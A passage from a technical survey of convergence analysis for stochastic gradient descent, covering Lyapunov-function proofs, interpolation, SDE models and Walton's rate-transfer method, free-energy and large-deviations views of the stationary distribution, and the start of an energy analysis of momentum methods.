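In the interpolation case, σ∗² = 0, some x* minimises every fᵢ at once, so the noise vanishes there. Changing the first output to 2 makes the two-example problem an interpolation problem. The slopes become x − 2 and 4(x − 2), and each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η)² or (1 − 4η)². At η = 0.1 these factors average 0.585, and the error has no floor. SGD with a constant learning rate thus converges exponentially to the exact solution, as *Unified analysis of SGD-type methods* (2023) states for smooth, strongly convex problems in general.

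Large networks often interpolate, but their losses are not strongly convex. Under the PL condition and interpolation, the descent lemma gives

E[f(x₊) − f*] ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²)(f(x) − f*),

if L bounds the smoothness of every fᵢ. The best choice, η = μ/L², gives a factor of 1 − 1/κ². This is still exponential, but the guaranteed number of steps grows with κ² instead of κ.

### Convex losses and the last iterate

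For a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, μ = 0 and the distance need not contract. The term that the first proof dropped now does the work. If each fᵢ is convex and L-smooth,

E‖x₊ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² − 2η(1 − 2ηL)(f(x) − f*) + 2η²σ∗².

Summing over T steps, the distances cancel in pairs, and for η < 1/(2L)

(1/T) Σ E[f(xₖ) − f*] ≤ ‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2η(1 − 2ηL)T) + ησ∗²/(1 − 2ηL).

By convexity, the average of the iterates has at most this expected excess loss. With η proportional to 1/√T, the bound is of order 1/√T. Under interpolation, a constant η gives a bound of order 1/T.

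Practitioners normally keep the last iterate, not the average. With exact gradients the loss falls at every step, so a bound on the average also covers the last iterate. This argument fails with noisy gradients. At η = 1/L under interpolation, the best earlier guarantee for the last iterate was of order 1/√T. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) proves a rate of 1/T, up to a factor of log³T, for every constant η below 2/L. The proof compares SGD with a copy that skips a block of updates and then uses the same samples. The constant in the bound is 1,056, so the result is informative about the rate but not about the loss after a realistic number of steps.

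| Loss | Noise | Learning rate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Bounded variance or growth condition | Constant | Squared distance falls like (1 − ημ)ᵏ to a floor proportional to η |
| Strongly convex | Bounded variance or growth condition | 1/k or stagewise | Squared distance of order 1/k |
| Strongly convex | Interpolation | Constant | Squared distance falls like (1 − ημ)ᵏ, no floor |
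| PL | Bounded variance | Constant | Excess loss falls like (1 − ημ)ᵏ to the floor ηLσ²/(2μ) |
| PL | Bounded variance | 1/k | Excess loss of order 1/k |
| Convex | Finite variance at the minimum | Constant, set to about 1/√T | Excess loss of the average iterate of order 1/√T |
| Convex | Interpolation | Constant | Excess loss of the average iterate of order 1/T |

### Energies with free parameters

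The convex proof amounts to choosing one member of a family of Lyapunov functions. Cortild, Ketels and colleagues (2026), in *Bias-Optimal Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write the family as

Eₜ = aₜ‖xₜ − x*‖² + ρ Σ (f(xₛ) − f*) − σ∗² Σ eₛ,

where both sums run over the steps s before t. The weights aₜ, ρ and eₜ are free non-negative numbers. The last sum subtracts an allowance for noise, so that the energy can fall on average although the distance may rise. If it does fall on average, its final value is at most a₀‖x₀ − x*‖², and therefore

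(1/T) Σ E[f(xₛ) − f*] ≤ a₀‖x₀ − x*‖²/(ρT) + ēσ∗²/ρ,

where ē is the average of the eₜ. The first part, the bias, comes from the starting point. The second is the variance. The earlier convex proof corresponds to aₜ = 1, ρ = 2η(1 − 2ηL) and eₜ = 2η².

Cortild and colleagues reduce the requirement that the energy fall to six inequalities between the weights, the constants η, L and μ, and two auxiliary multipliers. They then look for the weights that make the bias smallest, using numerical searches to guess formulas that they prove by hand. For η < 1/L, the best aₜ decreases from 1 to 0 over the run, and the result is

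L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2ηLT + 2(1 − ηL)) + ησ∗²/(2(1 − ηL)).

At ηL = 0.4, the bias term in the new bound is at least five times smaller than in the previous one, and the variance term six times smaller. The bias term can't be improved, because plain gradient descent on a Huber loss attains it. The new bound also covers learning rates between 1/(2L) and 1/L, where the old one doesn't apply.

At η = 1/L, they prove that no bound can combine the best bias of gradient descent, L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2T), with a finite multiple of σ∗². Accepting a slightly larger bias makes the variance finite. Doubling the bias, for example, gives a variance of 3ησ∗². For η between 1/L and 2/L, their bound with the best bias has a variance that grows exponentially with T, and it is an open question whether this is avoidable. A slightly larger bias again removes the growth.

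In the strongly convex case, the bias is φ^(2T)‖x₀ − x*‖² with φ = max(1 − ημ, ηL − 1), which is the exact worst case for gradient descent. This holds for every η below 2/L except 2/(μ + L), where the same conflict appears. These results assume that every fᵢ is convex. In the merely convex case, they apply to the average over the run.

### Convergence with probability one

All the bounds so far concern expectations. To show that an individual run converges, the standard tool is a theorem that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971. Let Zₖ, Aₖ, Bₖ and Cₖ be non-negative random quantities known at step k, with

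E[Zₖ₊₁ | the run up to step k] ≤ (1 + Aₖ)Zₖ + Bₖ − Cₖ.

If Σ Aₖ and Σ Bₖ are finite with probability one, then with probability one Zₖ converges to a finite limit and Σ Cₖ is finite.

Robbins and Siegmund called such a sequence an "almost supermartingale" (*Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value is never above its present one. By Doob's convergence theorem, it converges to a finite limit if it is bounded below. The proof divides Zₖ by the product of the factors 1 + Aᵢ, then subtracts the accumulated Bᵢ and adds the accumulated Cᵢ, both rescaled in the same way. The result is a supermartingale, and it is bounded below along each run because the sum of the Bᵢ is finite.

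The theorem applies to SGD when the learning rates satisfy the conditions that Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced in 1951,

Σ ηₖ = ∞ and Σ ηₖ² < ∞.

The first condition, that the learning rates sum to infinity, lets the iterates travel any distance, so they can recover from a bad starting point. The second, that the squared learning rates have a finite sum, keeps the total injected noise finite. The schedule 1/k satisfies both conditions, while 1/√k violates the second and a constant learning rate violates it more severely.

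For a smooth, strongly convex loss with bounded variance, set Zₖ = ‖xₖ − x*‖². Once ηₖ ≤ 1/L, the one-step recursion has the required form with Aₖ = 0, Bₖ = ηₖ²σ² and Cₖ = ηₖμZₖ. By the theorem, Zₖ converges to some limit Z and Σ ηₖZₖ is finite. If Z were positive, Zₖ would exceed Z/2 from some step on, and Σ ηₖZₖ would be infinite because Σ ηₖ is. Hence Z = 0, and xₖ converges to x* with probability one, though the argument gives no rate of convergence.

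### Losses that are not convex

Without convexity or the PL condition, the excess loss is the natural Lyapunov function, and the descent lemma with noise gives, for η ≤ 1/L,

E[f(x₊)] ≤ f(x) − (η/2)‖∇f(x)‖² + Lη²σ²/2.

Summing over K steps and using f ≥ f*,

(1/K) Σ E‖∇f(xₖ)‖² ≤ 2(f(x₀) − f*)/(ηK) + Lησ².

For large K the best constant learning rate is √(2(f(x₀) − f*)/(LKσ²)), and the bound becomes 2√(2L(f(x₀) − f*)σ²/K). If L, σ and the initial excess loss are all 1, then after 10,000 steps the bound on the average squared gradient norm is 0.028, which corresponds to a typical gradient norm of about 0.17. Halving that norm takes 16 times as many steps.

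The guarantee covers an average over the run, so the last iterate may have a large gradient. A small gradient also does not guarantee a low loss, since the iterate may be near a saddle point, such as the origin for (1 − uv)². The bound does not identify which iterates are good, and checking each one would need the full gradients that SGD avoids computing. An iterate chosen at random achieves the bound on average.

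With Robbins–Monro learning rates, the Robbins–Siegmund theorem also implies that, with probability one, the loss converges and the gradient norm comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. Weissmann proves this even when the variance grows in proportion to the excess loss. The loss may still converge to its value at a saddle point or a poor local minimum.

### Where a constant learning rate settles

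With a constant learning rate and noise that persists at the minimum, the iterates never stop moving. Their probability distribution can still converge, and the Foster–Lyapunov drift condition is the main tool for proving it. It requires a function V ≥ 1, a set S and constants c > 0 and b < ∞ with

E[V(x₊)] − V(x) ≤ −cV(x) + b·1_S(x),

where 1_S(x) is 1 inside S and 0 outside. Outside S, V falls on average by a fixed fraction. Inside S it may rise, but only by a limited amount. The run therefore cannot drift off to infinity, and it keeps returning to the region of low energy, as *Stochastic Methods in Variational Inequalities* (2023) puts the intuition.

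Merad and Gaïffas use V = 1 + ‖x − x*‖². With q = (1 − ημ)² and variance at most σ², the sharper recursion becomes E[V(x₊)] ≤ qV(x) + b, where b = η²σ² + 1 − q. Let S be the set where V ≤ 2b/(1 − q). Outside S, b is less than (1 − q)V/2, so each step reduces V in expectation by at least the fraction (1 − q)/2. On the noisy quadratic with η = 0.1, q = 0.81 and b = 0.2. S is then the interval |x| ≤ 1.05, and outside it V falls in expectation by at least 9.5% per step.

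Drift alone does not ensure that the effect of the starting point fades, so Merad and Gaïffas also assume that part of the noise has a positive probability density everywhere. From any point of S, the next step then has at least some fixed probability of landing in any given region, so runs from different starts repeatedly have a chance to merge. Together, drift and this property imply that there is a unique stationary distribution and that the distribution of xₖ approaches it at a rate ρᵏ with ρ < 1. The general theory gives a very pessimistic ρ, with 1 − ρ of order (ημ)³ instead of the expected value of about ημ. For ημ = 0.1, that is roughly 0.001 instead of 0.1.

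Mini-batches from a finite data set have no such density, since only finitely many next points are possible. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (2017) instead compares two copies of SGD that start at different points and use the same noise. In the two-example problem, the copies use the same example at each step, so the constant part of the slope cancels in the difference between them. At η = 0.1, the squared distance between the copies is multiplied by 0.585 on average at each step. Every start therefore leads to the same stationary distribution, although each copy keeps fluctuating.

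For a quadratic loss, the mean of the stationary distribution is x*. For other losses, the gradient still averages to zero over the distribution, but the mean can differ from x*. Neither proof gives the shape of the distribution. To study the shape, analysts usually approximate SGD by a stochastic differential equation and analyse its free energy.

Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime*, extend the drift argument to losses that are convex-like only far from the origin. They require xᵀ∇f(x) ≥ α‖x‖² − β for some α, β > 0. The function x² + 10 sin x satisfies this with α = 1 and β = 25, and it has a global minimum near −1.3 and a higher local minimum near 3.8. For small enough η, and noise with a suitable density, SGD again converges exponentially fast to a unique stationary distribution. But that distribution puts probability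 near both minima, and the general bound on its distance from a critical point does not shrink as η goes to zero. Yu and colleagues obtain a bias controlled by η only under further assumptions about the loss near its critical points.

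## Replacing the algorithm by a differential equation, and carrying the bound back

Analysing a differential equation instead of SGD avoids most of the order-η² terms in the discrete proofs. Turning a bound on the equation's solution into a bound on SGD takes a separate argument, and that argument fails for some learning rates and run lengths.

### Two continuous models

We count each step of SGD as η units of time, so k steps take t = kη. In a fixed time τ, SGD makes τ/η steps, and the exact gradients move the parameters by about −τ∇f(x), whatever η is. The mini-batch errors are uncorrelated from step to step. If each has variance at most σ², their combined effect on the parameters has variance at most (τ/η)·η²σ² = ητσ², which goes to zero with η. Over any fixed stretch of time, SGD with a small learning rate therefore stays close to the gradient flow.

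This averaging is the basis of the ordinary differential equation (ODE) method. Walton (2026), in *A Rate Transfer Method*, traces the method to a 1977 paper by Lennart Ljung and to closely related work by Harold Kushner from the same year, which Kushner and Dean Clark extended in a 1978 book. The method suits learning rates that decay to zero but have an infinite sum. As such a run continues, SGD follows the flow more and more closely over each stretch of time, so a Lyapunov function for the flow shows where the run can end up. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, credit Ljung with the first proof of this kind that SGD converges with probability one. Ljung had to assume that the iterates stay bounded, but later authors removed this assumption.

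The ODE method loses the noise altogether, and with it the fluctuations of SGD at a constant learning rate. To keep them, one adds a random term to the flow, which gives a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dX = −∇f(X)dt + √η A(X)^(1/2) dB.

Here A(x) is the covariance matrix of the mini-batch gradient at x, and B is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time s is Gaussian with variance s in each coordinate. One step of SGD corresponds to time s = η, so the random term has covariance η·η·A(x) = η²A(x), the same covariance as the noise in that step.

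Matching the mean and the covariance makes the model consistent with SGD as η goes to zero. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations Models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also require the model's noise to span the same directions as the noise in SGD. In least squares with n examples and more than n parameters, every mini-batch gradient is a combination of the n training inputs, so SGD moves only within the span of those inputs, and the model should do the same.

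The size of the noise matters as much as its direction. In the version of the two-example problem where x = 2 fits both examples, the slopes are x − 2 and 4(x − 2), so A(x) = 2.25(x − 2)². The noise vanishes at x = 2, and the SDE converges there exactly. If A(x) were replaced by a positive constant, the SDE would fluctuate around x = 2 forever, unlike SGD.

### Itô's formula and the generator

For an ordinary differential equation, the chain rule gives the rate of change of V. An SDE needs one more term. In a short time dt, Brownian motion moves by about √dt, so the square of the movement is of order dt and the second-order term in the Taylor expansion of V does not disappear. Itô's formula includes that term. Averaged over the noise, it reads

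(d/dt) E[V(X)] = E[LV(X)], with LV = −∇fᵀ∇V + (η/2) tr(A∇²V),

where ∇²V is the matrix of second derivatives of V and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The operator L is the generator of the SDE, and LV is the drift per unit of time. If V also depends explicitly on time, its time derivative is added.

For V = ½‖x − x*‖², the gradient is x − x* and the second-derivative matrix is the identity, so

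LV = −∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x*) + (η/2) tr A(x).

The trace of A is the variance of the mini-batch gradient. If it is at most σ² and f is μ-strongly convex, then LV ≤ −2μV + ησ²/2, and integrating gives

E‖X − x*‖² ≤ e^(−2μt)‖x₀ − x*‖² + ησ²/(2μ).

The result has the same form as the discrete bound, but its derivation takes two lines and needs no limit on η. The discrete step adds (η²/2)(‖∇f(x)‖² + tr A(x)) to V, and the SDE reproduces only the trace term.

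### A function that works for the flow and fails under noise

For a convex loss, the function V = t(f − f*) + ½‖x − x*‖² never increases along the gradient flow. Under the SDE, Itô's formula adds the term (η/2) tr((t∇²f + I)A), in which the weight t multiplies the curvature of the loss and the variance together. For an L-smooth loss this term is at most (η/2)(Lt + 1)σ². Integrating it and dividing by t gives

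E[f(X) − f*] ≤ ‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2t) + (ησ²/2)(Lt/2 + 1).

The second part of the bound grows with time. With L = σ = 1, η = 0.1 and a starting distance of 10, the bound is lowest at t ≈ 45, at 2.3, and rises to 25 by t = 1,000. On the quadratic x²/2, the true excess loss at t = 1,000 is about 0.025. Some growth in V is unavoidable, since the noise keeps the excess loss above zero and V contains t times the excess loss. The proof adds much more growth to the bound by discarding the term −t‖∇f‖², which on the quadratic cancels most of the added noise.

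Moucer and colleagues repair the argument by using a family of functions that decrease along the noiseless flow, rather than looking for one that decreases under noise. They choose the weights so that the variance term stays small.

One repair is to decay the learning rate. Suppose the rate at time t is η(t + 1)^(−α), and let the weight on the excess loss grow only as fast as the sum of the learning rates, like t^(1−α). The contribution of the starting point then falls like t^(−(1−α)). The variance contribution falls like t^(−(2α−1)) when α is between 1/2 and 2/3, and does not fall when α is 1/2 or less. The two balance at α = 2/3, which gives a rate of t^(−1/3) up to a logarithm. Francis Bach and Eric Moulines had earlier found the same change of regime at 2/3 by analysing SGD in discrete time, with a much longer proof.

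The other repair is averaging. Let X̄ be the average of X over the time from 0 to t, and use

V = t(f(X̄) − f*) + ½‖X − x*‖².

The average moves at the rate (X − X̄)/t and has no Brownian term of its own, so Itô's formula adds nothing for f(X̄), and the weight t never touches the variance. By convexity, the first part of V grows at most at the rate f(X) − f*. The second part changes on average by at most −(f(X) − f*) + ησ²/2. Adding them leaves ησ²/2, so

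E[f(X̄) − f*] ≤ ‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2t) + ησ²/2.

In the example above, the bound at t = 1,000 drops from 25 to 0.1, and the proof no longer uses smoothness. Combined with a learning rate that decays like t^(−1/2), averaging gives a convergence rate of t^(−1/2) up to a logarithmic factor. Moucer and colleagues also try non-uniform averages and find no further gain.

### Carrying the bound back to SGD

These bounds apply to X, not to the iterates xₖ. Qianxiao Li and colleagues, who introduced the SDE model of SGD, proved that averages under the two differ by at most a constant times η up to any fixed time. Moucer and colleagues note that the constant grows exponentially with that time. If it were eᵗ, then at η = 0.01 the guarantee would already be useless by t = 5, after 500 steps.

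Walton's rate-transfer method avoids the exponential by never comparing the two processes for long. It starts from a Lyapunov inequality for the SDE,

LV ≤ −λ(t)V + g(t),

where λ(t) is now the rate of contraction and g(t) collects the noise. The argument then has three steps:

1. Start SGD and the SDE from the same point and run both for a time equal to one step of length ηₖ. The expansions of the expected value of a smooth function agree to first order in ηₖ, so the expected values differ by at most a constant times ηₖ².
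2. Add these errors over a window of fixed length τ. At a constant learning rate, the window holds about τ/η steps, so the total error is at most a constant times τη.
3. At the end of the window, start a new copy of the SDE from wherever SGD has arrived. SGD itself continues without interruption. During the new window V contracts, and the contraction shrinks the error left over from earlier windows as well.

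With a constant contraction rate λ, the errors form a geometric series, τη(1 + e^(−λτ) + e^(−2λτ) + …), up to a constant. For τ = λ = 1 and η = 0.01, the sum is 0.016 however long the run is. Walton's theorem states the result for general learning rates. If η(t) is the learning rate at time t and tₙ is the sum of the first n learning rates,

E[V(xₙ)] ≤ e^(−Λ(0,tₙ))E[V(x₀)] + ∫ e^(−Λ(s,tₙ))(g(s) + Cη(s)) ds,

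where the integral runs from 0 to tₙ and Λ(s, t) is the integral of λ from s to t. This is the SDE's own bound with Cη added to g. Since g is usually proportional to η already, the transfer changes the constant in the bound but not the rate.

The theorem needs several conditions, besides a contraction rate λ(t) that stays bounded:

- The gradient and the square root of A are three times differentiable and change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Their second derivatives grow no faster than some power of ‖x‖.
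- V is non-negative and twice differentiable, and its derivatives also grow no faster than a power of ‖x‖.
- The learning rates are bounded and have an infinite sum.
- A high enough moment of the mini-batch gradient grows no faster than the same power of 1 + ‖x‖, and the same moment of the iterates stays bounded for the whole run.

The last part is about SGD, but Walton derives it from a Foster–Lyapunov inequality for the SDE, usually with a power of 1 + V in place of V, provided that the learning rates eventually fall below some threshold. The first condition excludes many neural networks. Even the small example (1 − uv)² fails it, because its curvature is unbounded. The theorem also gives no usable value for C.

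In the first of Walton's two worked cases, the loss is strongly convex, the noise has the same covariance everywhere and V is the squared distance to the minimum. Itô's formula gives λ = 2μ and g = η(t)σ². For learning rates a/kᶿ with 0 < θ < 1, the theorem gives an expected squared distance of order n^(−θ) after n steps, which is the known rate. At θ = 1, the rate depends on whether 2μa is greater than, equal to or less than 1. This dependence on μ is why the schedule 1/k was so slow at curvature 0.1.

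The second case is a version of heavy ball with a position x, a velocity v, a time step h and friction √μ. Written in terms of positions alone, its learning rate is η = h² and its momentum is β = 1 − h√μ, and it evaluates the gradient one step late. With d = x − x*, Walton uses the energy

V = f(x) − f* + ½‖v‖² + (√μ/2)dᵀv + (μ/4)‖d‖²,

for which LV ≤ −(√μ/2)V plus a noise term of order h. After n steps, the expected energy is at most e^(−√μhn/2) times its initial value plus a multiple of h. The floor is therefore of order √η, not η as for plain SGD. Heavy ball's accelerated rate would require h of about 1/√L, and the theorem covers only h below a threshold it does not specify. Walton presents both cases as shorter routes to known results.

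### Where the SDE is a poor model of SGD

The SDE remains stable at large learning rates. On the quadratic λx²/2 with constant noise, E[X²] changes at the rate −2λE[X²] + ησ², so it converges for every η and λ. The table compares the long-run value of E[X²] in the three descriptions for λ = σ = 1.

| η | Gradient flow | SDE | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0.95 | 19 |
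| 2.1 | 0 | 1.05 | diverges |

Letting the noise depend on position does not solve the problem. In the two-example problem where x = 2 is a perfect fit, the SDE predicts that the mean squared distance to x = 2 shrinks whenever η < 2.22. But one SGD step multiplies it by 1 − 5η + 8.5η², which is below 1 only when η < 0.59.

Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, point out that more refined SDE models do not contain the threshold 2/η either. Those models add corrections in powers of η times the curvature, an expansion that breaks down once this product is of order one, as it is at the edge of stability. Schmid and Murray instead derive equations for the mean and covariance of the parameters directly from the discrete update. On a quadratic with exact gradients, their covariance C obeys an equation with the terms −2λC + ηλ²C, whose sum is negative exactly when ηλ < 2. Without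 noise, their equations also recover the central flow, a smoothed description of training at the edge of stability. The equations lose accuracy when the parameter distribution is far from Gaussian.

The Gaussian noise of the SDE is itself an approximation. In the original two-example problem, each SGD step with η = 0.1 moves x a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 or 2, the values that best fit each example separately. An SGD run that starts between 1 and 2 therefore stays there, whereas the SDE leaves the interval with positive probability. The difference hardly matters for averages such as the mean squared distance, which on a quadratic depends on the noise only through its mean and covariance. It can matter a great deal for rare events, such as an escape from one minimum to another.

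Azizian and colleagues explain that when the loss has several minima, the time the SDE takes to approach its stationary distribution grows exponentially in 1/η. The available comparisons between SGD and the SDE are too weak over such times, so knowing the stationary distribution of the SDE does not give that of SGD. Walton's restarts do not solve this in general, because they require a V that contracts towards the region of interest from everywhere, and a loss with several separated minima usually has no such V.

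### Free energy as a Lyapunov function for the distribution

Since only the distribution of the parameters settles down under persistent noise, it is natural to look for a Lyapunov function of that distribution. One exists when the noise is uniform, with the same variance s² in every direction and at every point. The SDE is then a form of Langevin dynamics,

dX = −∇f(X)dt + √(2T) dB, with T = ηs²/2,

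and T plays the role of temperature. The probability density p of the parameters obeys the Fokker–Planck equation, which in this case is

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇(f + T ln p)),

where ∇· is the divergence. Define the free energy F = U − TS, where U = ∫fp is the expected loss and S = −∫p ln p is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Differentiating F and integrating by parts gives

dF/dt = ∫(f + T ln p + T)(∂p/∂t) dx = −∫p‖∇(f + T ln p)‖² dx ≤ 0.

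The free energy therefore never increases. It stops falling only when f + T ln p is constant, which means that p is proportional to e^(−f/T), the Gibbs distribution.

The expected loss does not have this property. On the quadratic x²/2 with η = 0.1 and s = 1, T is 0.05. If the parameters start in a Gaussian around the minimum with variance 0.001, the noise spreads them until the variance is 0.05. The expected loss rises from 0.0005 to 0.025, while the free energy falls from 0.102 to 0.029.

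The proof works because the loss and the noise both push probability along the gradient of one function, f + T ln p. For SGD, the noise term in the Fokker–Planck equation involves A(x), which varies with direction and position, so dF/dt loses its perfect square and F can increase. This happens, for example, with the loss (u² + v²)/2, η = 0.1 and noise variances of 1.5 along u and 0.5 along v. If the parameters start in the Gibbs distribution for the average noise, with variance 0.05 in each direction, F is at its minimum. The uneven noise then changes the variances to 0.075 and 0.025, and F rises from 0.058 to 0.065.

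In the extreme case of interpolation, SGD converges to a perfect fit and the distribution shrinks to a point. Its entropy then goes to minus infinity, so F goes to plus infinity at any fixed positive temperature.

A different function can sometimes replace the loss in the free energy. Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto showed in 2018 that the stationary distribution has the form e^(−Φ/T₀), where T₀ is proportional to η and Φ depends on the loss and the noise covariance. In the example with uneven noise, Φ is proportional to u²/1.5 + v²/0.5. Explicit formulas for Φ exist only in special cases such as linear regression, so this result does not give a computable free energy for a neural network.

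### The free-energy experiments

*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues, 2025) uses trained networks to test the hypothesis that SGD at a fixed learning rate settles in a distribution that minimises a free energy U − TS, for some temperature T that rises with the learning rate.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, for 1.6 million steps with 128 images per mini-batch. The network with 8 channels could not fit all the training data, but the one with 64 channels could. Rescaling the weights of these networks does not change their output, but it does change the effective learning rate. To prevent this, they projected the weights back onto a sphere of radius one after every step.

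The entropy of a distribution over so many weights cannot be measured accurately, so they estimated it, up to an unknown constant, from the distances between neighbouring points among 1,000 successive weight vectors. For each learning rate, they then looked for a temperature at which that run had a lower U − TS than the runs at all other learning rates.

For the small network, such temperatures existed over a wide range and rose steadily with the learning rate. Sadrtdinov and colleagues excluded the lowest learning rates, where training had not settled, and the highest, where the weights moved almost randomly over the sphere. The large network behaved similarly at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates, its loss and entropy kept falling together. The temperature, now estimated from the ratio of their changes during training, decayed towards zero. This is expected near a perfect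 fit, where the noise vanishes along with the loss.

The researchers chose the temperature separately for each learning rate so that free energy would be lowest at that rate. The hypothesis could fail only if no such temperature existed or if the temperatures did not rise with the learning rate. The experiments therefore test the shape of the curve relating loss to entropy. They compare each distribution only with those that SGD reached at other learning rates, not with all possible distributions. They also do not show that free energy falls during training, which a Lyapunov function would require.

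Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, 2025) extended the analogy to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Weight decay corresponds to pressure, and half the squared length of the weight vector corresponds to volume. They proved that, with uniform noise on the sphere, the stationary distribution minimises the matching thermodynamic potential.

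For real networks, they tested a consequence that does not require knowing Φ. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the logarithm of the learning rate should exceed its derivative with respect to the logarithm of the weight decay by exactly (d − 1)/2, where d is the number of weights. In a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 43,692 weights, this held to within about 3% after they smoothed the noisy entropy estimates. But the length of the weight vector alone accounts for the (d − 1)/2, because the theory makes it proportional to the fourth root of the ratio of learning rate to weight decay. Beyond that, the test checks that the entropy of the weights' direction depends on the two settings only through their product. The measured length differed from the formula when both settings were large, because the SDE omits the squared norm of the full gradient.

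### Where SGD spends its time in the long run

The large-deviations result of Azizian and colleagues applies to SGD itself, with a small constant learning rate and a loss that need not be convex. Large-deviations theory estimates the probabilities of rare events, such as a long climb against the gradient. For Gaussian noise of variance s² in each direction, the probability that SGD follows a path γ is roughly e^(−c/η), where the cost of the path is

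c = ∫‖dγ/dt + ∇f(γ)‖²/(2s²) dt.

The integral is zero along the gradient flow. Along the reversed flow, dγ/dt = ∇f, so the integrand is 2‖∇f‖²/s² and the integral over a climb of height H is 2H/s².

Azizian and colleagues group the points of zero gradient into connected components and find the lowest cost of moving from each component to every other. For a component i, choose one outgoing move from every other component so that following the moves always leads to i. The lowest total cost of such a choice is the energy Eᵢ. They prove that, in the long run, the share of time SGD spends near component i is approximately proportional to e^(−Eᵢ/η).

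Suppose a loss has a minimum at height 0, another at height 0.1 and a barrier at height 0.6 between them, with s = 1. The energy of each point is then twice the total climb needed to reach it from the other components. Reaching the lower minimum from the higher one takes a climb of 0.5, so the lower minimum has energy 1. The reverse climb is 0.6, so the higher minimum has energy 1.2. The barrier has energy 2.2, since it must be reached from both minima. At η = 0.1, SGD spends about e^(−2) ≈ 0.14 times as long near the higher minimum as near the lower one, and at η = 0.01 the ratio is about two in a billion. In general, the energy under Gaussian noise is 2f/s² plus a constant, as for the Gibbs distribution, so the global minimum has the lowest energy.

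Three more conclusions hold for other noise distributions. The share of time that SGD spends away from points of zero gradient and the share it spends away from the components with the lowest energy are both exponentially small in 1/η. For every saddle point or local maximum, there is also a local minimum that SGD visits exponentially more often.

Reaching the stationary distribution can take extremely long, however. In the example at η = 0.01, leaving the higher minimum requires a climb of 0.5, which has a probability of about e^(−100). A run that begins there will stay there for any realistic amount of training, so the stationary distribution does not describe it.

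With other kinds of noise, the lowest-energy component need not be the global minimum. Azizian and colleagues consider noise whose variance is proportional to the loss and larger in directions of higher curvature, a pattern that Takashi Mori and colleagues observed in neural networks. The effective barrier to leaving a minimum is then inversely proportional to its curvature but grows only logarithmically with the loss around it. SGD can therefore stay longer in a flat minimum than in a deeper but sharper one.

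The theorems assume that the noise has some variance in every direction at every point. With n training examples, the covariance of the mini-batch gradient has rank at most n − 1, so the assumption fails for any network with at least as many parameters as examples. It also fails wherever the network fits the data perfectly.

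## Choosing an energy for momentum methods

With exact gradients and a μ-strongly convex loss, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ, while the best momentum methods need a number proportional to √κ. Lyapunov functions for proving the momentum rate are harder to find because the state includes both position and velocity, and neither the loss nor the distance to the minimum decreases steadily.

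### Two updates and their differential equations

Boris Polyak's heavy-ball method of 1964 adds a fraction β of the previous displacement to each gradient step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ) + β(xₖ − xₖ₋₁).

Yurii Nesterov's method of 1983 extrapolates first and computes the gradient at the extrapolated point:

yₖ = xₖ + βₖ(xₖ − xₖ₋₁), xₖ₊₁ = yₖ − η∇f(yₖ).

For convex losses, the momentum coefficient is βₖ = (k − 1)/(k + 2), which rises from 0 towards 1. For strongly convex losses with η = 1/L, the usual choice is the constant β = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1).

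To pass to continuous time, count each step as √η units of time, not η. Write ẋ for the velocity and ẍ for the acceleration. Dividing the heavy-ball update by √η turns the new displacement into about ẋ + ½√η ẍ and the previous one into about ẋ − ½√η ẍ. If β = 1 − γ√η, comparing the terms of order √η gives

ẍ + γẋ + ∇f(x) = 0,

the equation of a particle that rolls on the loss surface with constant friction γ. Su, Boyd and Candès (2015), in *A Differential Equation for Modeling Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, did the same for Nesterov's update. Its coefficient is roughly 1 − 3/k = 1 − 3√η/t, so the friction is 3/t:

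ẍ + (3/t)ẋ + ∇f(x) = 0, starting at rest.

Over any fixed stretch of time, the iterates converge to the solution of the differential equation as η goes to zero. Early on, high friction makes the particle move slowly. Later the friction is low, and the particle overshoots the minimum and oscillates.

Practitioners usually fix β, often at 0.9, whatever the learning rate, and this gives a different limit. *Heavy-Ball Momentum Method in Continuous Time and Discretization Error Analysis* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known result that heavy ball with fixed β approaches gradient flow sped up by a factor of 1/(1 − β), which has no inertia. Its next correction is −η(1 + β)/(2(1 − β)³) times ∇²f∇f. On a quadratic of curvature λ with β = 0.9, this correction is 95ηλ times the main term, so the sped-up flow is accurate only when ηλ is far below 0.01. The particle equation keeps the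 oscillations that the sped-up flow loses.

### Total energy and the missing cross term

The natural first candidate is potential plus kinetic energy, E = f(x) − f* + ½‖ẋ‖². As for the weight on a spring, its derivative is −γ‖ẋ‖², so E never rises, but dE/dt = 0 at every turning point, where ẋ = 0. E is still positive there, so the inequality dE/dt ≤ −cE, which would give an exponential rate, fails for every c > 0.

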